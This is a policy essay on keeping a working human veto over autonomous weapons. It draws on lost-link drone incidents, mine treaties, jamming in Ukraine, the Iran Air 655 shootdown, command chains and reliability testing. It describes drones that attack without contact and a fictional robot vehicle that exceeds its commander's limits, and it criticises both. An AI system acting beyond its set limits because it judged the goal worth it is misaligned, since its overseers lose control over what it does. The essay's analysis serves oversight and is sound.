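On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter it was testing in Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew about 20 nautical miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The crew moved to another control station, restored the link and brought it back. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said that the crew had been out of contact with the helicopter for about 20 minutes and that it was some 40 miles from Washington.

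The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the helicopter to depart from its pre-set procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds, apparently from Aviation Week's reporting, that a command arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to start and cancelled it. If so, one message cancelled the routine without restoring the crew's control. A safer design would cancel a withdrawal only after an explicit order to resume, and would restart the routine if the link failed again.

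The fault had not appeared in the Fire Scout fleet's more than 1,000 flight hours. While the crew had no control of the helicopter, Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, the officer responsible for American air defence, had to consider whether to let it run out of fuel, "hopefully" over a farmer's field, or shoot it down. AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reports that fighters were about to take off when the crew regained control, although Winnefeld said the military was "not close" to shooting.

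A year earlier, the US Air Force had gone further after losing control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. The drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures to down" it in a remote area, according to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009). The drone hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries.

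Leaked Pentagon documents later gave more detail, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) takes from The New York Times. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan when an F-15E destroyed its engine with a missile. The drone's controller then regained contact at the last minute and steered it into the mountain. The official release does not explain why the Reaper kept its course.

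In both cases the military had time to act because the aircraft was large, its position was known, and it could fly for a long time. A force can hardly rely on finding and shooting down a small munition with ten minutes of fuel.

A fault that cuts the link can also disable the withdrawal routine. In June 2015 a fuel leak caught fire on an American Predator drone. The fire damaged its electrical system, data link and flight controls, so the drone could not fly its lost-link route and crashed, according to the Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion*. Another Predator lost contact in May 2009 and did not return. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) says it is presumed to have crashed, although nobody had found the site. A withdrawal routine therefore needs a back-up that works even after most of the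 weapon's systems have failed.

### What the law on mines requires

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Moored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed. These rules cover three situations that autonomous weapons also face: loss of control, leaving the permitted place, and a failed attack.

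The convention is a better precedent for the idea than for enforcing it. It applies only if every party to a war has joined it, and states without suitable mines only had to convert their existing ones "as soon as possible". A later article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, though it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

The CCW's protocol on landmines, *Amended Protocol II* (1996), is more exact. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, it allows at most 10% to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up mechanism, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

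Of 1,000 mines, then, up to 100 may survive the first deadline, and only one may still work at the second. The back-up may therefore fail in only one of the 100 remaining cases:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

If the main mechanism is more reliable than the protocol requires, the back-up can be less reliable. If 2% of mines survived the first deadline, for example, the protocol would allow the back-up to fail in one case in 20.

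The one-in-100 limit applies to mines whose main mechanism has already failed, perhaps because of a hard landing, so a back-up that the same landing would break is of little use. The protocol avoids much of this problem by requiring "self-deactivation", in which a component the mine needs, such as a battery, irreversibly runs down. A battery runs down even if the timer is broken. A drone's fuel also runs out, but that only ends the flight, and the warhead may still be live on the ground.

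A rule for autonomous weapons could copy this structure, with two deadlines and a permitted failure rate for each. The CCW talks have so far discussed only "timely" deactivation, without putting a figure on it. The figures for mines would be far too loose, because a weapon that searches for targets can do much more harm in an hour than a mine that waits for someone to step on it. As an illustration, a rule might allow one weapon in 100 to remain able to attack a minute after its permission ends, and one in 100,000 after ten minutes. The back-up could then fail on one in 1,000 of the weapons still able to attack after the first minute.

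The protocol also has gaps that a new rule should not copy. For scattered mines other than anti-personnel ones, it requires self-destruction or neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay inside a marked, fenced and monitored area need no timer. But if the enemy drives out the soldiers monitoring the area, they no longer have to maintain the fence or keep watch, and the mines may stay dangerous indefinitely. An autonomous weapon that depends on its operator's supervision for safety has the same weakness when an enemy cuts the link.

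### How jamming in Ukraine affects the veto

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links so widely that a drone programmed to withdraw whenever it lost contact would often fail to reach its target. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock on to the image of a target and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. The website Trench Art dates their large-scale use on small quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. In June 2026, pilots still flew the drones to the target area by hand and software steered the last stretch, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026).

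The pilot of one of these drones still chooses the target and can refuse to attack it, and so keeps the veto, but loses the power to abort when the link fails. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses contact 1.5 km from its target. Nobody can call off the attack during its last minute, compared with the last 12 seconds for the diving munition in the earlier example. The pilot cannot know in advance when the chance to abort will end, because that depends on where the enemy is jamming.

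Guidance software can make a pilot's choice of target less exact. One Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that his system had learned to recognise objects such as cars and motorcycles. If he marked a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, he said, the system would adjust to the car. Ukraine maintains that a human must make any decision to strike, but if two cars are near that point, the software may choose between them.

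Russia has reportedly removed the control link from some drones. The standard Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, needs an operator and a radio. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a version with a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna, which finds and attacks targets by itself. A human can therefore veto its attacks only before launch.

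On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. Such parts are good evidence that a drone could recognise targets, but weaker evidence of what happened on a particular flight, since a drone whose operator has chosen the target may carry similar software.

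Loss of contact can also be deliberate. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. If a force plans for its drones to operate without contact, losing contact cannot trigger a withdrawal, and only limits on time, area and targets remain. The article also notes that such drones may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators might never learn whether a person with a working link would have stopped the attack.

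### The enemy's influence over withdrawal

If a weapon withdraws whenever it loses contact, an enemy can force it to withdraw by cutting the link, but if it continues, its operator cannot recall it. No routine removes this conflict, because the weapon receives no signal whether its operator has nothing to add or is ordering it to stop.

Suppose a force sends 100 drones against vehicles and jamming cuts off 60 of them before they strike. If those 60 withdraw, the force makes only 40 attacks. If they carry on, it makes all 100, but nobody can stop 60 of them. If an operator with a working link would have aborted 2% of those 60, the force makes an average of 1.2 wrongful attacks that it could have prevented. On an empty road at the front, the figure might be 0.1%, and 60 attacks would seem a lot to give up. Near a town it might be 10%, which means an average of six wrongful attacks.

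The 60 is not fixed either, because an enemy that learns jamming sends drones home has a reason to jam more. A commander who relies on the rate of lost links from peacetime exercises will therefore underestimate how many missions withdrawal will cut short.

Some lawyers want people to be able to intervene throughout. In JURIST, Elliot Winter of Newcastle University prefers this to weaker proposals that require only the ability to cancel, suspend or modify attacks. Taken literally, his approach would require a weapon to withdraw as soon as its link failed. This would give the enemy the most influence, because breaking the link would force the weapon to withdraw.

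The 2012 US directive's rule that armed drones may not attack new targets after losing contact is more workable. The risk of jamming is a fairly good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has chosen, especially if the strike is seconds away. It is a much weaker reason to let the drone keep searching for targets, because the people who might notice a mistake have been cut off and the drone may have an hour of fuel left. A time limit on the attack would also help. If the drone has not struck within, say, 60 seconds of losing contact, it should break off because the operator's view of the target is out of date.

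This compromise still lets an enemy stop a search by jamming it. A force that finds this unacceptable can narrow the area, shorten the mission or use a different weapon, but it should not treat jamming as permission to drop the limits.

### Restarting after a withdrawal

Regaining contact should not automatically restore permission. The weapon should report its position, fuel, faults and current orders, and stay withdrawn until someone gives a new order.

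The Navy's response to the Fire Scout incident is a useful model for handling a weapon that fails to withdraw properly. The Navy grounded the helicopters, imposed operating restrictions, developed a software fix and planned to brief its leadership before flights resumed. It first expected to resume flights in early September, but Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) gives 20 September as the resumption date and reports that the flights moved from Maryland to Yuma, Arizona.

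Public rules seem to say little about who may restart an autonomous weapon, so a force will probably have to write its own. This is one possible arrangement:

| Reason for withdrawal | Condition for restarting | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | The link has been steady for a set time, and the original permission is still valid | The operator |
| Expired time | Someone has checked the area again and set new limits | The holder of engagement authority |
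| Boundary crossed | Engineers or the crew know why, and the weapon's position is reliable | The holder of engagement authority |
| Target no longer matching | A person has looked at the target again | Whoever may permit a new engagement |
| Recall order | The reason for the recall no longer applies | The person who gave the order, or a superior |
| Failure to follow the routine | Engineers have found the cause and tested a fix | A senior authority outside the unit |

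The operator can approve a restart after a lost link because nobody has withdrawn the permission. But the time limit should keep running while the weapon waits. If a munition has permission to search for 25 minutes, and it searches for 10 and then circles out of contact for 12, it has three minutes left. Resetting the limit would let the operator extend the mission, which only the holder of engagement authority may do. The munition also should not resume an attack that the lost link interrupted, because the operator has not seen the target for 12 minutes.

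Repeated dropouts also need a limit. After the third in one mission, for example, the decision could move to the holder of engagement authority, who is under less pressure to finish it and can consider whether the link is good enough to supervise the weapon at all.

Approval from outside the unit matters most after an unexplained failure, because a commander who is short of drones has a strong reason to put one back into use as soon as it seems to be working. Every weapon of that type may have the same fault, so the unit should keep the others on the ground until engineers know which ones have it.

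## Reporting the weapon's state up the chain of command and deciding who may stop it

A person who spots a wrong attack may not have the authority to stop it, and the commander who has that authority may be on another ship or in another country. The commander can use it only if the reports they receive are accurate and recent.

### Engagement authority and weapons control status

Engagement authority belongs to a post, so it passes to whoever takes over the watch. A commander can delegate it to a junior officer when time is short, or keep it at a higher level when a mistake would be especially serious. The power to stop an attack can belong to a different post from the power to start one, although it is easy to write orders as if they were one power.

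Air-defence forces also use a weapons control status, a standing rule that a commander can change by radio:

| Status | What a crew may fire at | An aircraft nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has identified as hostile | The crew holds |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew holds |

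A commander who changes the status from "weapons free" to "weapons tight" vetoes many possible attacks at once, before any of them begins. "Weapons hold" restricts only future shots. It is easy to confuse with "hold fire", the emergency order that also covers missiles already in flight.

The status is also an instruction to people, and the software may be set differently. If a commander announces "weapons tight" and a battery stays in automatic mode, it will still fire at whatever its software labels hostile. The wrong label on the British Tornado in 2003 would arguably have met the "weapons tight" condition for firing. So a commander who changes the status needs to be told which mode each system is in.

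### Command by negation

Navies often give subordinates more freedom. Under command by negation, a fleet commander puts one officer in charge of air defence, another in charge of fighting surface ships, and so on. These officers act on their own judgement and report what they intend to do, and the commander steps in only to object.

An officer may report a planned action and proceed unless a commander objects, just as a weapon under human veto proceeds unless a person stops it. This is fast and still works if the radio fails, but because silence counts as consent, a commander who missed or misunderstood the report appears to have agreed.

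If an autonomous weapon fires unless its crew objects, and the crew lets it fire unless the commander objects, an attack can go ahead without anyone having approved it. A force that commands its officers by negation should probably require the crew to approve each attack whenever time allows, so that at least one person has decided to attack.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack. But the ship's Aegis system recorded its sensor data on tape, and investigators could compare that data with what people told each other. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs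 the seven-minute flight from the tapes and from testimony.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport.

| | What Aegis recorded | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only a code of a type that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military code that matched Iranian F-14 fighters |
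| Height | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet when the first missile left | "Descending"; 7,800 feet in the ship's report afterwards |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots in the same report |
| Identity | Nothing, because Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft | "F-14", and once "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner at take-off, but the equipment that queried transponders kept pointing at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered.

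In the last half-minute before Rogers decided, one sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The investigators never fully explained his reports. He may have misread the falling range as height, or unconsciously fitted the numbers to the attack he expected. Rogers could not easily check, because the large screens in front of him did not show height. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had relied only on the data in the system, he "might not have engaged".

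A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides was reporting the same aircraft as 4131, and the Vincennes adopted that number. Soon afterwards, 4474 was reused for an American jet more than 100 miles away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

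The tapes give this account some support. About two minutes before the launch, someone on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. That jet was flying at 448 knots, much closer to the speed in the ship's report than the airliner's real speed was. But it was then at 11,900 feet, and the system dropped the track 40 seconds later, probably before most of the calls of "descending". The mix-up could explain one wrong answer to the captain, but it could hardly explain all the calls that followed.

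Fogarty concluded that no confusion of tracks had occurred. But he had checked whether two aircraft shared the number 4131 at the same time, which would not show that the airliner's old number had passed to another aircraft. The tapes also did not record what Rogers and his two main advisers did at their own consoles, so nobody can establish which number Rogers looked up. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, returns to the question using Fogarty's data.

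Other people had better information. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that the Vincennes had the better radar picture. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* also says that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. One of Carlson's crew recalled telling an officer on the Sides that the flight was civilian, but the officer did not remember hearing it. Another described growing excitement and yelling aboard the Sides about a commercial aircraft. The Sides had just come under the tactical control of the Vincennes, so objecting would have meant contradicting the ship in charge.

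The USS Vincennes told the task force commander, who was on a ship in Bahrain, that an Iranian F-14 was closing and that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He had about three minutes to object. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no working data link, and the airline schedules were in a different office from the one where he followed the fight, so in effect he approved the ship's identification of the aircraft with little means of checking it.

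Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing, then turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Before the first missile left 17 seconds later, the operator at the missile console asked a colleague to confirm the order aloud, and the colleague did. Their exchange checked that Rogers wanted to fire, but not whether the target was an F-14.

### Who may stop an attack, and who may overrule the stop

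If anyone may stop an attack, the person who notices the error does not have to find somebody senior first. Suppose ten people follow an engagement, and each would notice 20% of wrong attacks and wrongly stop 1% of valid ones. (The figures are illustrations.) If they judge independently:

| | Wrong attacks stopped | Valid attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One person may stop | 20% | 1% |
| Any of ten may stop | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% |

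Letting anyone stop the attack is clearly better for munitions that target trucks, but in missile defence, missing one valid interception in ten could mean losing the ship. The benefit also depends on people judging independently, which is rare in a control room. Three other people on the Vincennes supported the report that the airliner was descending, but it's unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. Carlson's crew had their own radar and were in another room, so their objection would have been worth more than a fourth opinion from the Vincennes.

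Letting only one post stop the weapon avoids many false stops and makes it clear who must act. But the person in that post may be busy, as Rogers was with the gunboats, or may be the one who is wrong.

For a weapon that searches for targets, a reasonable compromise is to let anyone with access to the command circuit suspend a single engagement, but let only the holder of a named post resume it. In missile defence, anyone should be able to object aloud, but the holder of engagement authority or a designated deputy should decide. The objection needs a fixed phrase, such as "stop, track 4131", because a listener can acknowledge "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) and still continue the engagement.

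Only someone with engagement authority should be able to overrule a stop, and only by giving a new order after hearing why the attack was stopped. An attack should never resume just because a timer has run out. Rank alone is also a poor reason to resume. If the person who stopped the attack has seen children near the target, a general who has not seen the picture has no evidence to counter that. If the target is plainly civilian, an order to resume does not make the attack lawful.

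It is harder to decide when a distant commander should be able to stop a ship from defending itself. The rules in the Gulf in 1988 made defending the ship its captain's primary responsibility and let captains act without asking permission when there was no time to ask. This was sensible because a mistaken veto by a commander in Bahrain could have killed a crew. Distant commanders can more safely restrict a defensive system between attacks, and they should stop an interception only if they have information the captain lacks.

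### What a status report should contain

The report to Bahrain had a label, a direction, a distance and an intention. A commander who may have to stop an autonomous weapon needs more. The entries here are invented, for an air-defence battery at 10:41:20:

| Item | Invented entry | What it lets the commander do |
|---|---|---|
| Mode and default action | Automatic; fires unless vetoed | Know what silence will cause |
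| Targets engaged | Track 22: labelled hostile, climbing, no military code | Question the label |
| Weapons in flight | One; impact in 15 seconds, abort possible for 10 | Choose an order that covers it |
| Stop orders | None sent | Avoid assuming that someone else has acted |
| Link quality | Last reply 1 second ago; no lost messages | Judge whether an order will arrive |
| Time of the information | 10:41:20 | Work out what has changed |

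If someone has sent a stop order, the entry should record the latest of the order's five states, from sent to confirmed, that the crew can verify.

Now suppose the commander is looking at the battery's report from 20 seconds earlier. It shows track 22 as a proposed target, with no weapons in flight and 15 seconds until the system fires. The commander learns that track 22 is a friendly jet and orders "cease engagement", which stops the firing sequence but does not recall missiles. That would be the right order if 15 seconds still remained.

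In fact, the interceptor left five seconds ago. It takes 20 seconds to reach the jet and needs five seconds to abort, so a "hold fire" order could still work for another ten seconds, but nothing on the screen gives the commander a reason to send one. The jet's crew may die even though the report was accurate when the battery sent it and the commander responded sensibly.

Showing the age of the report would help, but a hurried commander may not work out whether the 15 seconds have passed, so the console can do it instead. Because the battery fires by default, the display should switch from "none in flight" to "assume launched" once the 15 seconds have passed without a newer message.

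The system should also send these reports automatically. On the Vincennes, the officer advising Rogers on the air threat also had to talk to the task force by radio. Fogarty found that this made it harder for the officer to assess the aircraft independently, and recommended separating the two jobs. A commander who keeps asking the crew for updates can weaken the crew's own veto.

### Responsibility for a veto that nobody used

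Rogers could have refused to fire, and his advisers could have challenged the report of a descent. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct. The senior officers who reviewed his findings disagreed about how much the mistaken report mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, and criticised the air-defence adviser for not glancing at the console in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the aircraft's height would have been decisive with so little time left.

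Another released copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that Central Command censured one officer and that the defence secretary ordered the censure withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon disciplined nobody but planned to change the displays and introduce psychological testing for Aegis operators.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems often become a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France 447. A veto could make this worse, because people can then blame the operator for not stopping a wrongful attack.

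The Vincennes case fits her argument only partly. Fogarty called Aegis's performance "excellent" and attributed much of the error to stress, even though the screens the captain relied on could not show altitude. But he also recommended changing those screens, and the crew was not punished.

One reply to Elish is that operators are sometimes at fault. An operator who sees a bus, has time to stop the attack and lets it continue is responsible for that choice, however bad the software. Another is to look further up the chain of command. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, so talk of a responsibility gap is misleading. That is true, but when many people share those decisions, each of them can still have an excuse.

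Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' war crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. They also have a duty to seek out reasonably available information.

In *Command Responsibility*, Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses this doctrine to define meaningful human control as whatever a commander needs in order to command responsibly. By this test, the weapon's design must let commanders understand its abilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate any unexpected action.

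The three-part test gives a commander concrete duties instead of an abstract standard, and makes it harder to blame an untrained operator. However, a weapon that nobody can stop could pass all three parts. Jensen and Sharp, in their article for the Lieber Institute, compare some aspects of an autonomous weapon's design to unforeseeable weather, for which commanders are not responsible. But a commander can foresee that a weapon with no receiver will not respond to an order to stop.

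Command responsibility is also an awkward basis for criminal charges, because it requires a war crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish, and a machine cannot commit one. It works better as a guide for design and inquiry. After a wrongful attack, investigators can check whether the person with the veto had time, accurate information, a working link and the authority to use it. If any of these was missing, they should investigate whoever was responsible for providing it. If all four were present, the person with the veto has a case to answer.

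### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that constant control gives up the speed of autonomy and depends on links that an enemy can break. Their model extends mission command to machines. Devitt used "meaningful human command" earlier for her advance control directives, which list what a system may do. The newer model leaves the machine more discretion because it is based on the commander's intent.

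In one fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, but the vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour on learning of it.

This behaviour is good in an ambulance, where waiting might kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A munition that cannot reach its commander and crosses a boundary to achieve its purpose has removed the limit that made its launch acceptable. The US directive instead requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to end the engagement or obtain human input.

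The change of words also drops two useful elements, a means of intervening and enough time to use it. According to Hepworth and colleagues, definitions of meaningful human control commonly include both, but their own model relies on the controls and norms of the whole human–machine team. Pakistan's distinction at the UN between care and capacity applies here, because a commander can state the intent carefully and still have no capacity to stop what follows.

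Hepworth and colleagues' model would also let a machine divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines. A stop order would then have to reach all of those machines, including some the commander may not know about. They acknowledge that trust between a commander and a machine cannot be mutual, that forces still need ways to verify that a machine follows human norms, and that people may treat an autonomous vehicle like a loyal dog. The proposal is a useful account of how to give orders to a machine, and a force could adopt it for that purpose while keeping a separate requirement for a veto and an abort.

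### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable for the command. The Pentagon was to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December. It plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the month and choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and it wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

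So far, none of this changes who may stop an attack. Engagement authority stays with the posts that already hold it, because the approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, and the published deadlines concern staffing, purchasing and legal powers.

The command could still affect the veto indirectly. One of the deadlines concerns new career fields in robotics, which might keep operators in the job long enough to master it. If the command also gains control over purchasing, it could require the same stop controls and status reports on every drone it buys. But if it starts running its own operations, its drones may fly in another commander's area, and the orders will have to specify which commander can call them off.

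## Testing whether the veto works

A force may have named the people who can stop an attack without knowing whether they would manage it. The four conditions of a working veto (time, information, a command path and authority) can all be measured in a trial. Suppose a crew supervises 500 proposed engagements, and the organisers have secretly made 40 of them wrong. (All the results are invented.)

| Measure | Result | Condition it mainly tests |
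|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagements stopped in time | 26 of 40 (65%) | All four together |
| Correct engagements wrongly stopped | 23 of 460 (5%) | Information |
| Delay from order to effect | Usually 4 seconds, but over 9 for the slowest 5% | Time |
| Weapons that obey a stop order | 52 of 55 (95%) | Command path |
| Displays that match the weapon's real state | 190 of 200 spot checks (95%) | Information |

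The force can't tell from the 65% what to fix, so the organisers also need to record why the other 14 wrong engagements went ahead. Perhaps the crew failed to notice six, was still waiting for permission in three, gave an order that the weapon didn't carry out in two, and gave the order too late in three. A better display might have helped the crew notice the first six, but a faster radio would not have.

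Counting vetoes of correct engagements matters because a crew that vetoed everything would stop all 40 wrong engagements. The Department of Defense similarly states in its directive on autonomous weapons that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

The organisers can check the displays by comparing them at random moments with an independent recording of what each weapon was doing. The direction of the ten errors matters because a display that shows an active munition as stopped endangers the people near its target, whereas the opposite error mostly wastes the crew's time.

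### How much testing a claim needs

If a weapon ignores a share *p* of stop orders, the chance that it obeys *n* orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a weapon that ignores 1% of orders and a trial of 300:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A weapon whose veto fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a weapon does so, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For any number of trials without a failure, dividing three by that number gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

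| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

Groups of weapons need far more testing. In the earlier example, each of 12 munitions had to abort on command more than 99.9% of the time to give the operator a 99% chance of stopping them all. Demonstrating that reliability would take about 3,600 trials without a failure.

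Results for crews are just as uncertain. A crew that stops 26 of 40 wrong engagements could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 50% to 78%. An increase to 30 of 40 with a manufacturer's new display would therefore not be enough to show that the display helps.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. If one crew presses the same button 300 times in an afternoon with one radio and one munition, the force learns a lot about that radio and very little about its other radios.

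### Conditions that nobody tried

The 1% limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose all 300 trials used a clear radio link, but in war 20% of stop orders go out during jamming, and half of those fail. Then at least 10% of all stop orders would fail, ten times the limit the testers reported.

Spreading the trials over more conditions has limited value because it leaves fewer trials for each combination. Five kinds of link, four target counts and three levels of tiredness make 60 combinations, so 300 trials allow five of each. After five trials without a failure, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 45%. The trials set no upper limit on the failure rate for an untested combination. The Navy's Fire Scout helicopters had flown more than 1,000 hours before one failed to follow its lost-link routine.

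Testers can't try every combination, so they should concentrate on those that are most likely in war and those in which a failed stop would do the most harm. Simulation can add thousands of trials, but a simulated radio fails only in ways its programmers thought of.

### A realistic trial

The crew should not know when errors will come or how many there will be. Even then, a crew that sees 40 errors in 500 proposals soon learns to expect one in about every 12, and will be more suspicious than a crew that sees one in 1,000. At that lower rate, a trial would need 40,000 proposals to include 40 errors. A reasonable compromise is to run the concentrated trial and also insert an occasional error into ordinary training shifts over many months. If the crew does worse on those shifts, that result is the better indication of how it would perform in war. The weapons must be inert or simulated, because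 a crew that misses an error will let the attack go ahead.

The test should use ordinary crews rather than the manufacturer's operators, and some of the planted errors should come late in a dull night shift or just after a change of watch. The organisers can then add simultaneous targets until the crew starts missing errors. Knowing how many targets it takes to reach that point helps the commander plan, and is more useful than knowing only that the crew passed.

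Testers can take equipment faults from the directive's definition of failure, which includes degraded communications, jamming, false signals, decoys, coding errors, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The designers would script only situations they had anticipated, so a separate team should devise the unanticipated ones and keep them secret.

The authority to stop an attack also needs testing. The organisers can keep the officer who holds it busy, or put them out of contact, and see whether anyone else stops the attack. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the House's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would require procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. A trial would show whether the crew knows who is responsible, even in the middle of the night.

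### Retesting after a change

Section 3 of the US directive requires realistic testing, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Changes made after the first operational tests must go through new checks to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new "operating states", such as an added automatic mode, and for changes in how the system moves between states.

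A software update could disable a veto during those moves between states without anyone noticing, as the Patriot launcher that fired when it was brought to ready in 2003 shows. A retest should therefore try every route into a state in which the weapon can fire, and check that the stop control works on each.

The directive sets no numerical pass mark. Before development, officials check that the plans call for testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Testers should write down the pass mark before the trial, because afterwards they may be tempted to decide that 65% was enough.

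Earlier trials count as evidence for a new software version only if the change could not have affected the stop function, and in a large program it is hard to be sure of that. A force that updates its software every month cannot run 300 live trials each time, but it can rerun thousands of simulated trials automatically, as the directive recommends where feasible, and add a few live trials to test the radios and the crew.

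### The shrinking test office

The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks the armed forces' weapon tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO found several causes for the decline.

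GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The office's funding could also shrink by two-thirds under the Pentagon's latest request, the Arms Control Association reports. Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting the committee's markup. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against realistic enemies.

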